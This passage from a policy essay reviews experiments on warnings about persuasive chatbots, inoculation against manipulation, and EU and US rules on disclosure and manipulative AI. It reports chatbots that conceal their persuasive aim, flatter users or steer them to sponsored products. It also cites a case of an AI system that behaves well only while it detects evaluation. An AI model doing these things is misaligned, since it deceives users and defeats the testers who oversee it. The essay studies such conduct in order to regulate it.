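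The 48% is also less certain than its interval suggests. The warnings reduced the change by about 2 points, while unwarned people moved by about 8 points on average, so the reduction is closer to a quarter than a half. This comparison is rough because the two averages weight the topics differently, but the result clearly depends on how one combines the topics.

If a general warning does work this well, people may not need to see a chatbot's instructions, only a reminder that it can have an agenda. This would also help to explain why DiGiuseppe and Robison's notice about bias in AI generally had a significantly smaller effect than their warnings that ChatGPT favoured the other party. People who read the general notice learned that some bias might remain despite developers' efforts to produce balanced answers. This describes a flaw rather than a motive, which Orchinik and Rand's warning did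 describe and which is the subject of persuasion knowledge.

Orchinik and Rand's warning also seems to have had fewer unwanted side effects. It had no significant effect on people's trust in generative AI, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's stronger partisan warning lowered trust in chatbots and made people less willing to have a chatbot challenge their views again. Orchinik and Rand suggest that their warning protected people specifically against political persuasion. But general trust in AI doesn't show how well people can tell when a chatbot is right, and they didn't test whether warned people could still learn from one that was.

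### Why other warnings did less

Warnings about political messages don't always work, even when they concern the exact message in front of the reader. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies of adverts matched to people's personalities, with 666, 432 and 669 participants. Each person rated 15 real political adverts from Facebook. Ten suited the person's level of openness to new experiences, and five of those ten came with a pop-up warning. The final version of the warning said that the advert's style seemed tailored to appeal to the reader, probably as a result of "psychological microtargeting".

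People found the matched adverts more persuasive, and the pop-ups made no meaningful difference. The studies were large enough to have at least a 94% chance of detecting a 5% reduction in persuasiveness, so the results are fairly strong evidence against even a small benefit. But the researchers measured how persuasive people thought the adverts were, which may differ from how much the adverts changed their minds.

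The table sets this result beside the other notices.

| Experiment | What people learned | What the AI or advert influenced | Change in influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot's aim, method and orders to conceal | Political opinions | Fell by about half |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can be told to persuade | Political opinions | Fell by about half, or less in points |
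| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The AI leans towards the other party | Beliefs about economics | Fell by 23–28% |
| Carrella and colleagues | The advert's style suits the reader's personality | Ratings of political adverts | No meaningful change |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | The chatbot tends to agree with users | Views of a personal dispute | No clear change |
| Biased autocomplete | The AI is biased | Opinions on topics people were writing about | No clear change |
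| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot promotes certain books | Choice of book | Fell by about a sixth, possibly by chance |
| Greubel and colleagues | The bank's bonus depends on the investor's choice | Choice of fund | No clear change |

No experiment has compared these kinds of notice directly, for example by putting an intent disclosure, a flattery warning and a sponsorship disclosure on the same chatbot. Orchinik and Rand compared a general warning with a specific one, and DiGiuseppe and Robison compared bias with and without a direction, but both tested only political topics. Explanations for the differences between the rows are therefore educated guesses.

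Being specific may help, but it doesn't explain why some disclosures worked and others failed. It could account for the difference between the British card, which told people exactly which position the chatbot would push, and the disclosure to investors, who never learned which fund would earn the bank its bonus. But shoppers in the bookshop could see exactly which books had sponsors, and most still chose a sponsored one. Orchinik and Rand's general warning also worked without identifying a position.

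Disclosing the order to conceal might also matter, because people may resist more when they learn that someone meant to deceive them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants felt somewhat more deceived after reading about the order, which may be part of why they judged the campaign harshly. But disclosing it isn't essential for reducing persuasion, since Orchinik and Rand's warnings did so without mentioning concealment.

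A better explanation is that the notices that worked concerned arguments people could resist by arguing back. Someone who opposes a flat tax and reads that a chatbot is meant to change her mind can defend her position in her replies. Shoppers looking for a thriller have no position to defend and may not mind being sold one. People shown a tailored advert may know it is a sales pitch, but they cannot reply to it.

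Persuasion is harder to notice when people write with an AI, because there is hardly an opponent. AIhub quotes Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, as saying that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded" and seems more like expressing his own thoughts with some help. Knowing about other people's tactics may therefore be of little use. The wording of the warnings may also have made them less effective. The researchers modelled them on warnings in real AI applications, according to Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*. Such notices usually describe the tool as imperfect rather than as having a purpose.

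Some of the contrast may also come from how researchers measure influence, since a drop in trust on an opinion scale may not change what someone buys.

Researchers could test this directly by having the same chatbot argue for a policy with some people and sell an investment fund to others, then showing half of each group its instructions. A card reading "This chatbot is instructed to make you choose Fund A" would be as explicit as the one in the British experiment. If showing the instructions halved the political effect but not the sales effect, the setting would be the more likely explanation. If it halved both, the earlier sponsorship disclosures were probably too vague.

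### Teaching people the techniques beforehand

Teaching people common manipulation techniques could help even against chatbots whose owners lie, because unlike disclosure, it doesn't require anyone to admit to persuading. The approach is based on inoculation theory, which compares a weakened example of manipulation to a vaccine. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment that showed about 5.4 million people 90-second YouTube ads about techniques such as scapegoating and false choices. In the game *Bad News*, players learn manipulation techniques by producing misinformation themselves.

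Inoculation has had fairly good results against ordinary misinformation. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, in which inoculation improved discernment without making people distrust everything. But it also cites five studies in which people learned to recognise emotional manipulation but got no better at telling true from false unless they were also prompted to think about accuracy.

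In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' own experiment too, recognising a technique and resisting it did not always go together. They had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot that used five kinds of manipulation, including flattery and favouring one brand. Two groups learned about these techniques beforehand, and people in one of those groups also had to write an example. For two other groups, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked and asked them to think again when separate software detected manipulation. One of these groups could dismiss the dog's question, but the other had to type a reply.

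| Group (30 people each) | Followed the manipulative suggestions |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Learned the techniques beforehand | 60.0% |
| Learned the techniques and wrote an example | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat, could dismiss it | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat, had to reply | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference. Half of the people without help picked a hotel that was more expensive and had worse reviews than the alternative, compared with 13% of those who got this warning. But the warning didn't make people more likely to flag messages as manipulative, and 80% of all participants never flagged a manipulative message. The lessons beforehand may well have helped, since a drop of about 12 percentage points is large, but the groups of 30 were too small to be sure.

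The dog also raised about four false alarms per person over 28 messages, so some of its effect may have come from making people generally wary. Still, the hotel result is encouraging because it concerns a choice rather than a political opinion. The warning appeared while the chatbot was praising the worse hotel, and people could look up the ratings and prices.

The evidence for a longer lesson is weaker. In Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Train Yourself as an LLM*, 274 Americans either played a game in which they acted as a language model in training or watched a video about the history of AI. An AI then asked them to donate to Save the Children, tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, or recommended a hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower among people who had played the game, but the result only just reached statistical significance.

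Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal, so the lesson may have made people more resistant to good causes too. Among those who paid, players gave more to the charity and less to the scammer than people who had watched the video. This is weak evidence of discernment, because the lesson also affected who paid at all.

Lessons and disclosures could work together. Someone who has learned how a chatbot can slant a comparison would know from an intent disclosure when to check for those tactics. Nobody has tested the combination on chatbots.

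### A model from political advertising

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose adding the chatbot's intent and instructions to the AI-identity disclosure. Their model is Regulation (EU) 2024/900, the EU's law on political advertising. Under that law, political adverts must be labelled as such and include the sponsor's name. If an advertiser uses personal data to decide who sees an advert, recipients must also be able to learn the main criteria and the logic behind the selection.

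The regulation doesn't cover AI chatbots. If lawmakers extended its approach to them, voters discussing a flat tax with a campaign's chatbot would learn who was behind the chatbot, which side it argued for and how it had been instructed to persuade them.

Carrella and colleagues' results with pop-ups suggest that explaining why someone received a particular advert does little to make it less persuasive, though people may want to know anyway. Disclosing a chatbot's aim has much better support, at least for political arguments. Orchinik and Rand's results raise the possibility that a standard sentence about AI persuasion would protect voters nearly as well as disclosing a chatbot's full instructions, and it would be far easier to require. But like a general error warning, this sentence would be the same for every chatbot and give campaigns no reason to behave better.

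## What should regulators require besides, or instead of, disclosure?

A disclosure notice can be worth requiring even if it doesn't make a chatbot less persuasive, because disclosure rules have purposes besides protecting users' judgement. But when a company profits from bad advice, regulators can usually protect people better by restricting the advice than by requiring a notice about it.

Bans on manipulative AI and disclosure requirements both have legal limits. The EU's ban covers only serious harm, and the US Constitution restricts what the government can make companies say.

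### Four reasons to require a notice

A disclosure rule can help users judge what an AI tells them, respect their right to know what they are dealing with, let researchers and regulators trace where content came from, or deter companies from doing things they would have to admit. Judging whether a rule achieves each of these aims requires a different kind of evidence.

Experiments on persuasion mainly test whether disclosure improves users' judgement, but disclosure can serve other purposes. It can fulfil a right to know even if people don't decide better, as long as they notice and understand it. It can also make AI outputs traceable, which requires a mark that survives copying and editing but no human reader. Whether disclosure deters manipulation or bias depends on how companies respond. In Sah and Loewenstein's study, clients did better under disclosure largely because many advisers turned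 down pay they would have had to disclose.

Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025) is a policy brief on the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. It says that labels may improve transparency, but also calls for other safeguards, such as media literacy education and limits on how far platforms spread AI content.

Aims other than protecting users' judgement make a good case for requiring AI to identify itself, but they do little to justify a general error warning. Identifying the AI takes only a line of text, and it matters when someone could mistake the AI for a person, as on a sales call. A law would also protect honest companies from losing business to rivals that don't disclose, since bots that identified themselves sold far less in the experiment by Luo and colleagues. Regulators could easily prove a violation, because a recording shows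 whether the bot identified itself. These reasons support one clear notice where people might be mistaken, but not reminding lonely users of companion chatbots every three hours that they are talking to an AI.

### Disclosures that someone can check

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing a political chatbot's intent roughly halved its influence, and they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. An auditor would need the instructions the company gave the model, a record of every change to them, details of the payments the company receives and a sample of conversations. If a company claims in its disclosure that its chatbot compares funds on cost alone, but instructs the chatbot to favour Fund A, it has made a false statement that a regulator can punish.

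For sponsorship, *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) proposes that companies disclose referral fees, revenue sharing and any other commercial tie that could influence an AI agent's decisions, but it doesn't treat disclosure as enough. Disclosure works only for people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative they can switch to, and an agent's user may never see the options it rejected. Routine sales testing can also bias a chatbot even if none of its instructions are biased, so auditors would have to test its behavior as well as read its instructions.

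**Testing notices first.** Bubb's proposal to test disclosures and keep the ones that work would suit AI well, because companies can show different notices to different users at almost no cost. A regulator could randomly assign people to see a notice or not, give both groups a mixture of sound and slanted advice, and record what they choose. It should decide in advance how large a benefit would justify requiring the notice. The Federal Trade Commission's test of the mortgage broker notice shows the value of testing, since it found that the notice led borrowers to choose more expensive loans.

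The main objection to testing notices is that the results go out of date. Users get used to a notice, companies adjust their sales pitch, and a new model may be more persuasive than the one tested. Lawmakers could give each notice an expiry date and renew it only if it passes another test. Retesting would take money and patience, but a study with a few thousand participants costs very little compared with a rule that affects millions of people.

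Regulators could require notices that software can read, because people stop reading notices they see every day and software doesn't. For example, a bank could attach a hidden tag to each recommendation, stating the fund's fees and the bank's commission. The customer's own software could then read the tags and list the cheapest suitable fund first. EU law already requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and the March 2026 draft of the EU's code of practice included a free public tool for checking them, according to Harbottle & Lewis' *EU AI Act Transparency Obligations*. Those marks show only that AI made something, so tags for commissions would need a new rule and a common format.

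The customer's software must also act in the customer's interest. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a shopping agent that finds the same item at $450 and $425 and buys it for $450 because the agent's company has a deal with the seller. The customer may never learn about the cheaper offer. An agent like this could read all the tags correctly and still ignore them.

### Rules about what the chatbot does

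Regulators could limit what companies tell their models to do. EU financial law (MiFID II) already bars firms from giving staff incentives to recommend one investment when another would suit the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to clarify that a comparable limit applies to programming an AI system to favour a product.

They also propose a "dominance screen". If two products offer the same benefits and one never pays less than the other after fees, the firm shouldn't recommend the worse one unless it documents something about the client that reverses the ranking. The firm would record its recommendations and the alternatives it considered so that someone could check them.

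This works for index funds because arithmetic can show which one is better, but it wouldn't work for thrillers or tax policy, where no right answer is agreed. A narrower rule could still apply in those areas, such as a ban on instructing a chatbot to conceal its aim or invent facts.

**Duties of loyalty.** Lawyers must put their clients' interests before their own, and some researchers want similar duties for companies whose AI acts for users. The paper *AI loyalty* describes an AI system as loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones visible and puts users' interests first. Disclosure is only one part of loyalty under this definition.

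Genasci Smith and colleagues would place the duty on developers and deployers, since software has no legal personality and no assets to pay damages with. These companies would have to disclose their commercial ties, and would also be forbidden to steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests. They would need informed consent to use an agent's data for anything beyond the user's instructions, and the user's approval before the agent took certain high-stakes actions. The duty would cover only tasks that a user had delegated, starting with regulated fields such as finance and healthcare.

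Courts are unlikely to impose such a duty, so Congress would have to create it. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would ban agents from benefiting their provider in ways that harm the user and require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

Rules for AI agents would be hard to enforce. Someone whose agent books an overpriced partner hotel will probably never find out, and the loss is too small to sue over. Genasci Smith and colleagues concede that private lawsuits wouldn't be enough, and want agents to have verifiable digital identities so that regulators can trace a harmful action to the company behind the agent. Kolt (2026) doubts that conventional monitoring and enforcement will work for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

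**Outside tests.** Outside testers can check for disloyalty without understanding how a model reaches its decisions. They could pose as 1,000 customers with identical needs, change only which fund pays the bank a commission, and see whether the recommendation changes. To test for sycophancy, they could describe quarrels from each side and count how often the chatbot tells both people they were right. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), commissioned by Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, offers a legal framework for evaluating agents' loyalty.

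However, a chatbot may behave well only while someone is testing it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* describe an AI system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, stops its bad behaviour and resumes it afterwards. Testers would need to look like ordinary customers, repeat their tests without warning and compare the results with records of real conversations.

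### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the AI Act goes further than any notice by banning some manipulative AI outright. A breach can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is more than twice the maximum for a missing Article 50 notice. The ban on manipulation applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
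2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. According to the European Commission, it can cover a system that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data or learned them because they improved its performance.

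The last condition, significant harm, excludes most of the conduct that researchers have tested. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how severe, widespread and lasting it is and how vulnerable the people are. But the effect on individuals must always be significant. A chatbot that causes large losses by selling fraudulent products could meet this threshold, but one that persuades shoppers to choose a different thriller couldn't. Under the guidelines, the ban doesn't even cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort.

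A related ban covers AI that exploits people's age, disability or social and economic situation. Loneliness by itself isn't one of these, so if either ban applied to the widower's companion, it would be the general ban on manipulation.

The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about the system's objectives and gives people accurate information to judge for themselves. A campaign chatbot instructed to hide its aim hardly fits that description. But the ban would still apply only if someone could show that the chatbot was likely to cause significant harm, and changing a person's opinion about a tax probably wouldn't count.

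One reason for such a high threshold is that advertising and ordinary argument also change people's decisions. Another is that a vague ban with fines this large could discourage useful products. The Commission favours a narrow reading because of the fines. Ordinary commercial steering is therefore mostly a matter for consumer law, which prohibits misleading and aggressive practices without requiring significant harm. Under EU consumer law, even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts people's decisions.

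In 2026 the EU banned two more AI practices and kept its existing bans, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The new bans took effect on 2 December. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) describes them as stronger protection for children, including a restriction on AI that generates or alters certain realistic images.

### When a notice becomes a defence

A notice doesn't automatically excuse a company from the ban on manipulative AI in Article 5 of the EU AI Act. The ban can apply even when people know that someone is trying to influence them, if they can't resist. The Commission's guidelines add that deepfakes and chatbots may distort people's behaviour despite the notices that Article 50 requires. The Act's introductory text also says that meeting the transparency duties doesn't make the use of an AI system lawful (European Commission's *Recital 137*).

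But a notice can help a company's case. The guidelines treat visible labels as a way to reduce the risk of deception and encourage providers to disclose what their systems can and can't do. A chatbot that makes up facts by accident may fall outside the ban if its provider warned users properly, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

Companies get some credit for warnings whether or not the warnings work. Suppose a company knows from its own tests that its chatbot flatters people into cutting off their relatives. It could retrain the model, which might make the chatbot less popular, or add a warning banner like those Ibrahim and colleagues tested. The banner would be much cheaper, and if a user later sued, the company's lawyers could cite it as evidence that she knew the risk. That would leave her worse off than having no banner, even if the banner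 had never changed anyone's decisions.

Under California's bot law, disclosure alone is enough to avoid liability. Regulation Best Interest, which covers US brokers' recommendations to ordinary investors, is stricter because it also requires brokers to consider costs and reasonably available alternatives.

Regulators could give a company credit for a notice only if the company can show that the notice reduced the particular harm at issue. This would be fairer than ignoring notices completely, because a good warning can prevent harm and companies should have a reason to write one. It would also give companies a reason to run the experiments that regulators need.

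### What US law allows

A US law that makes a company publish something regulates its speech, so the company can challenge it under the First Amendment. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts apply.

| Test | When courts use it | What a law needs to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | Narrow tailoring to a compelling interest, which few laws achieve |
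| *Central Hudson* | For commercial speech | It directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | For purely factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, without an undue burden |

A Colorado law required social media platforms to warn minors about the supposed health effects of using them. The notices had to reappear every 30 minutes (Goldman (2025), *Colorado’s Mandatory Social Media “Warning Labels” Are Unconstitutional*). A federal judge held that the notices weren't commercial speech. The judge blocked enforcement while the case continued because the law would probably fail strict scrutiny (Calvert (2026), *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech*).

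Courts can also block laws that require warnings on ordinary products. In February 2026, another judge blocked a Texas law requiring warnings on food containing any of 44 ingredients, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Law Requiring Food Warning Labels Likely Unconstitutional* (2026). The state had dictated the exact wording, and the court didn't accept it as uncontroversial fact. But in 2019 an appeals court upheld a city rule requiring shops to tell customers about radiation guidelines for carrying a phone in a pocket.

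California's law on AI training data has fared better in court so far. It requires developers to publish summaries of the data they used, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law, reasoning that the summaries could help people compare models. The judge wrote that it "strains credulity" that no consumer could use the information (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), but applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test and warned that xAI might still win. The case was before an appeals court in June.

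These rulings suggest that notices such as "This chatbot is AI" and "We earn a commission on this fund" should be among the easiest to defend, because they state facts about a product. A warning that a chatbot's flattery may damage relationships looks more like Colorado's notice, because a company could dispute the science behind it.

Intent disclosures for political chatbots may be the hardest to require, although they have some of the best evidence behind them. A campaign's chatbot sells nothing, so a court might well apply strict scrutiny. In September 2026 a federal judge blocked a Montana law against undisclosed AI in political adverts (Charles, 2026, *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes*). US courts have upheld rules that make political adverts name their sponsor, so a state might have more success requiring a chatbot to name its sponsor than requiring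 it to publish its instructions.

A law's stated aim could also matter in court. If a state defended AI-identity disclosures as a way to make chatbots less persuasive, a company could cite the experiments in which disclosure didn't have that effect. The state would have a stronger case if its aim were to stop people from mistaking a machine for a person, because the disclosures plainly do that.

Consumer protection agencies can act without requiring disclosure. The FTC can pursue unfair or deceptive business practices, and in 2024 it acted against DoNotPay for exaggerating what its "AI lawyer" could do. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned false marketing rather than chatbots that steer users. The FTC's endorsement guidelines already call for disclosing connections that could affect a recommendation's credibility, but it's unclear how the agency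 will apply them to AI agents. If a bank calls its chatbot impartial while paying for it to sell aggressively, the agency has a fairly ordinary deception case. If the bank says nothing, the agency has to discover the steering and then show that the silence was misleading or the practice unfair.

### One bank, three rules

Suppose 1,000 customers of a bank each invest €100 a month for ten years. The bank's chatbot offers Funds A and B from Greubel and colleagues' experiment, with the fees charged in euros. Fund B is better for payments of this size. If the market stays flat, choosing A costs a customer €2 per payment, or €240 over the ten years. The bank earns more from A and instructs the chatbot to promote it.

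With a **label**, the bank tells customers that they are talking to an AI and that it has a financial interest in their choice. In the experiment, 47.9% of similar investors chose the better fund after such a disclosure, compared with 87.7% without advice. The table uses these results.

With **an audited disclosure**, a message beside the recommendation reads "The bank earns more if you choose Fund A and has instructed this assistant to recommend it." An auditor checks the message against the chatbot's instructions and the bank's accounts. Nobody has tested this on fund choices, so the table's figure is based on the assumption that it halves the chatbot's effect, as the intent disclosure did for political opinions.

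Under a **conduct rule**, the bank may not recommend a fund that is worse for the customer in every market, so the chatbot has to recommend B. The table is based on the cautious assumption that customers do no better than they would without advice.

| Rule | Choose Fund B | Choose Fund A | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 479 | 521 | About €125,000 |
| Audited disclosure | 678 | 322 | About €77,000 |
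| Conduct rule | 877 | 123 | About €30,000 |

The audited disclosure could do much worse than this. If it removed only a sixth of the chatbot's effect, which is the best estimate for the bookshop label, about 545 customers would choose B. It could also do better, because a bank might drop the instruction rather than show customers such a message.

The conduct rule has to account for how much each customer invests. For someone who invests €50 a month, Fund A is the better choice, so a simple ban on recommending it would harm smaller savers. The chatbot would need to ask how much the customer plans to invest, and the bank would need to keep the answer for auditors.

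Article 5 probably wouldn't help these customers, since €240 over ten years is hardly significant harm, but financial law might. In the EU, a chatbot that recommends a particular fund based on someone's circumstances is generally giving investment advice, so the bank must act in the client's best interests. In the US, regulators have said that recommending the more expensive of two otherwise equal products isn't in a retail customer's best interest.

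A bank could try to evade the dominance screen by making the funds slightly different. If Fund A came with a free monthly market report, it would no longer be worse in every respect, and the screen might not block the recommendation. A regulator could still challenge the recommendation under the broader duty to act in the client's interest, but would have to argue about what the report was worth.
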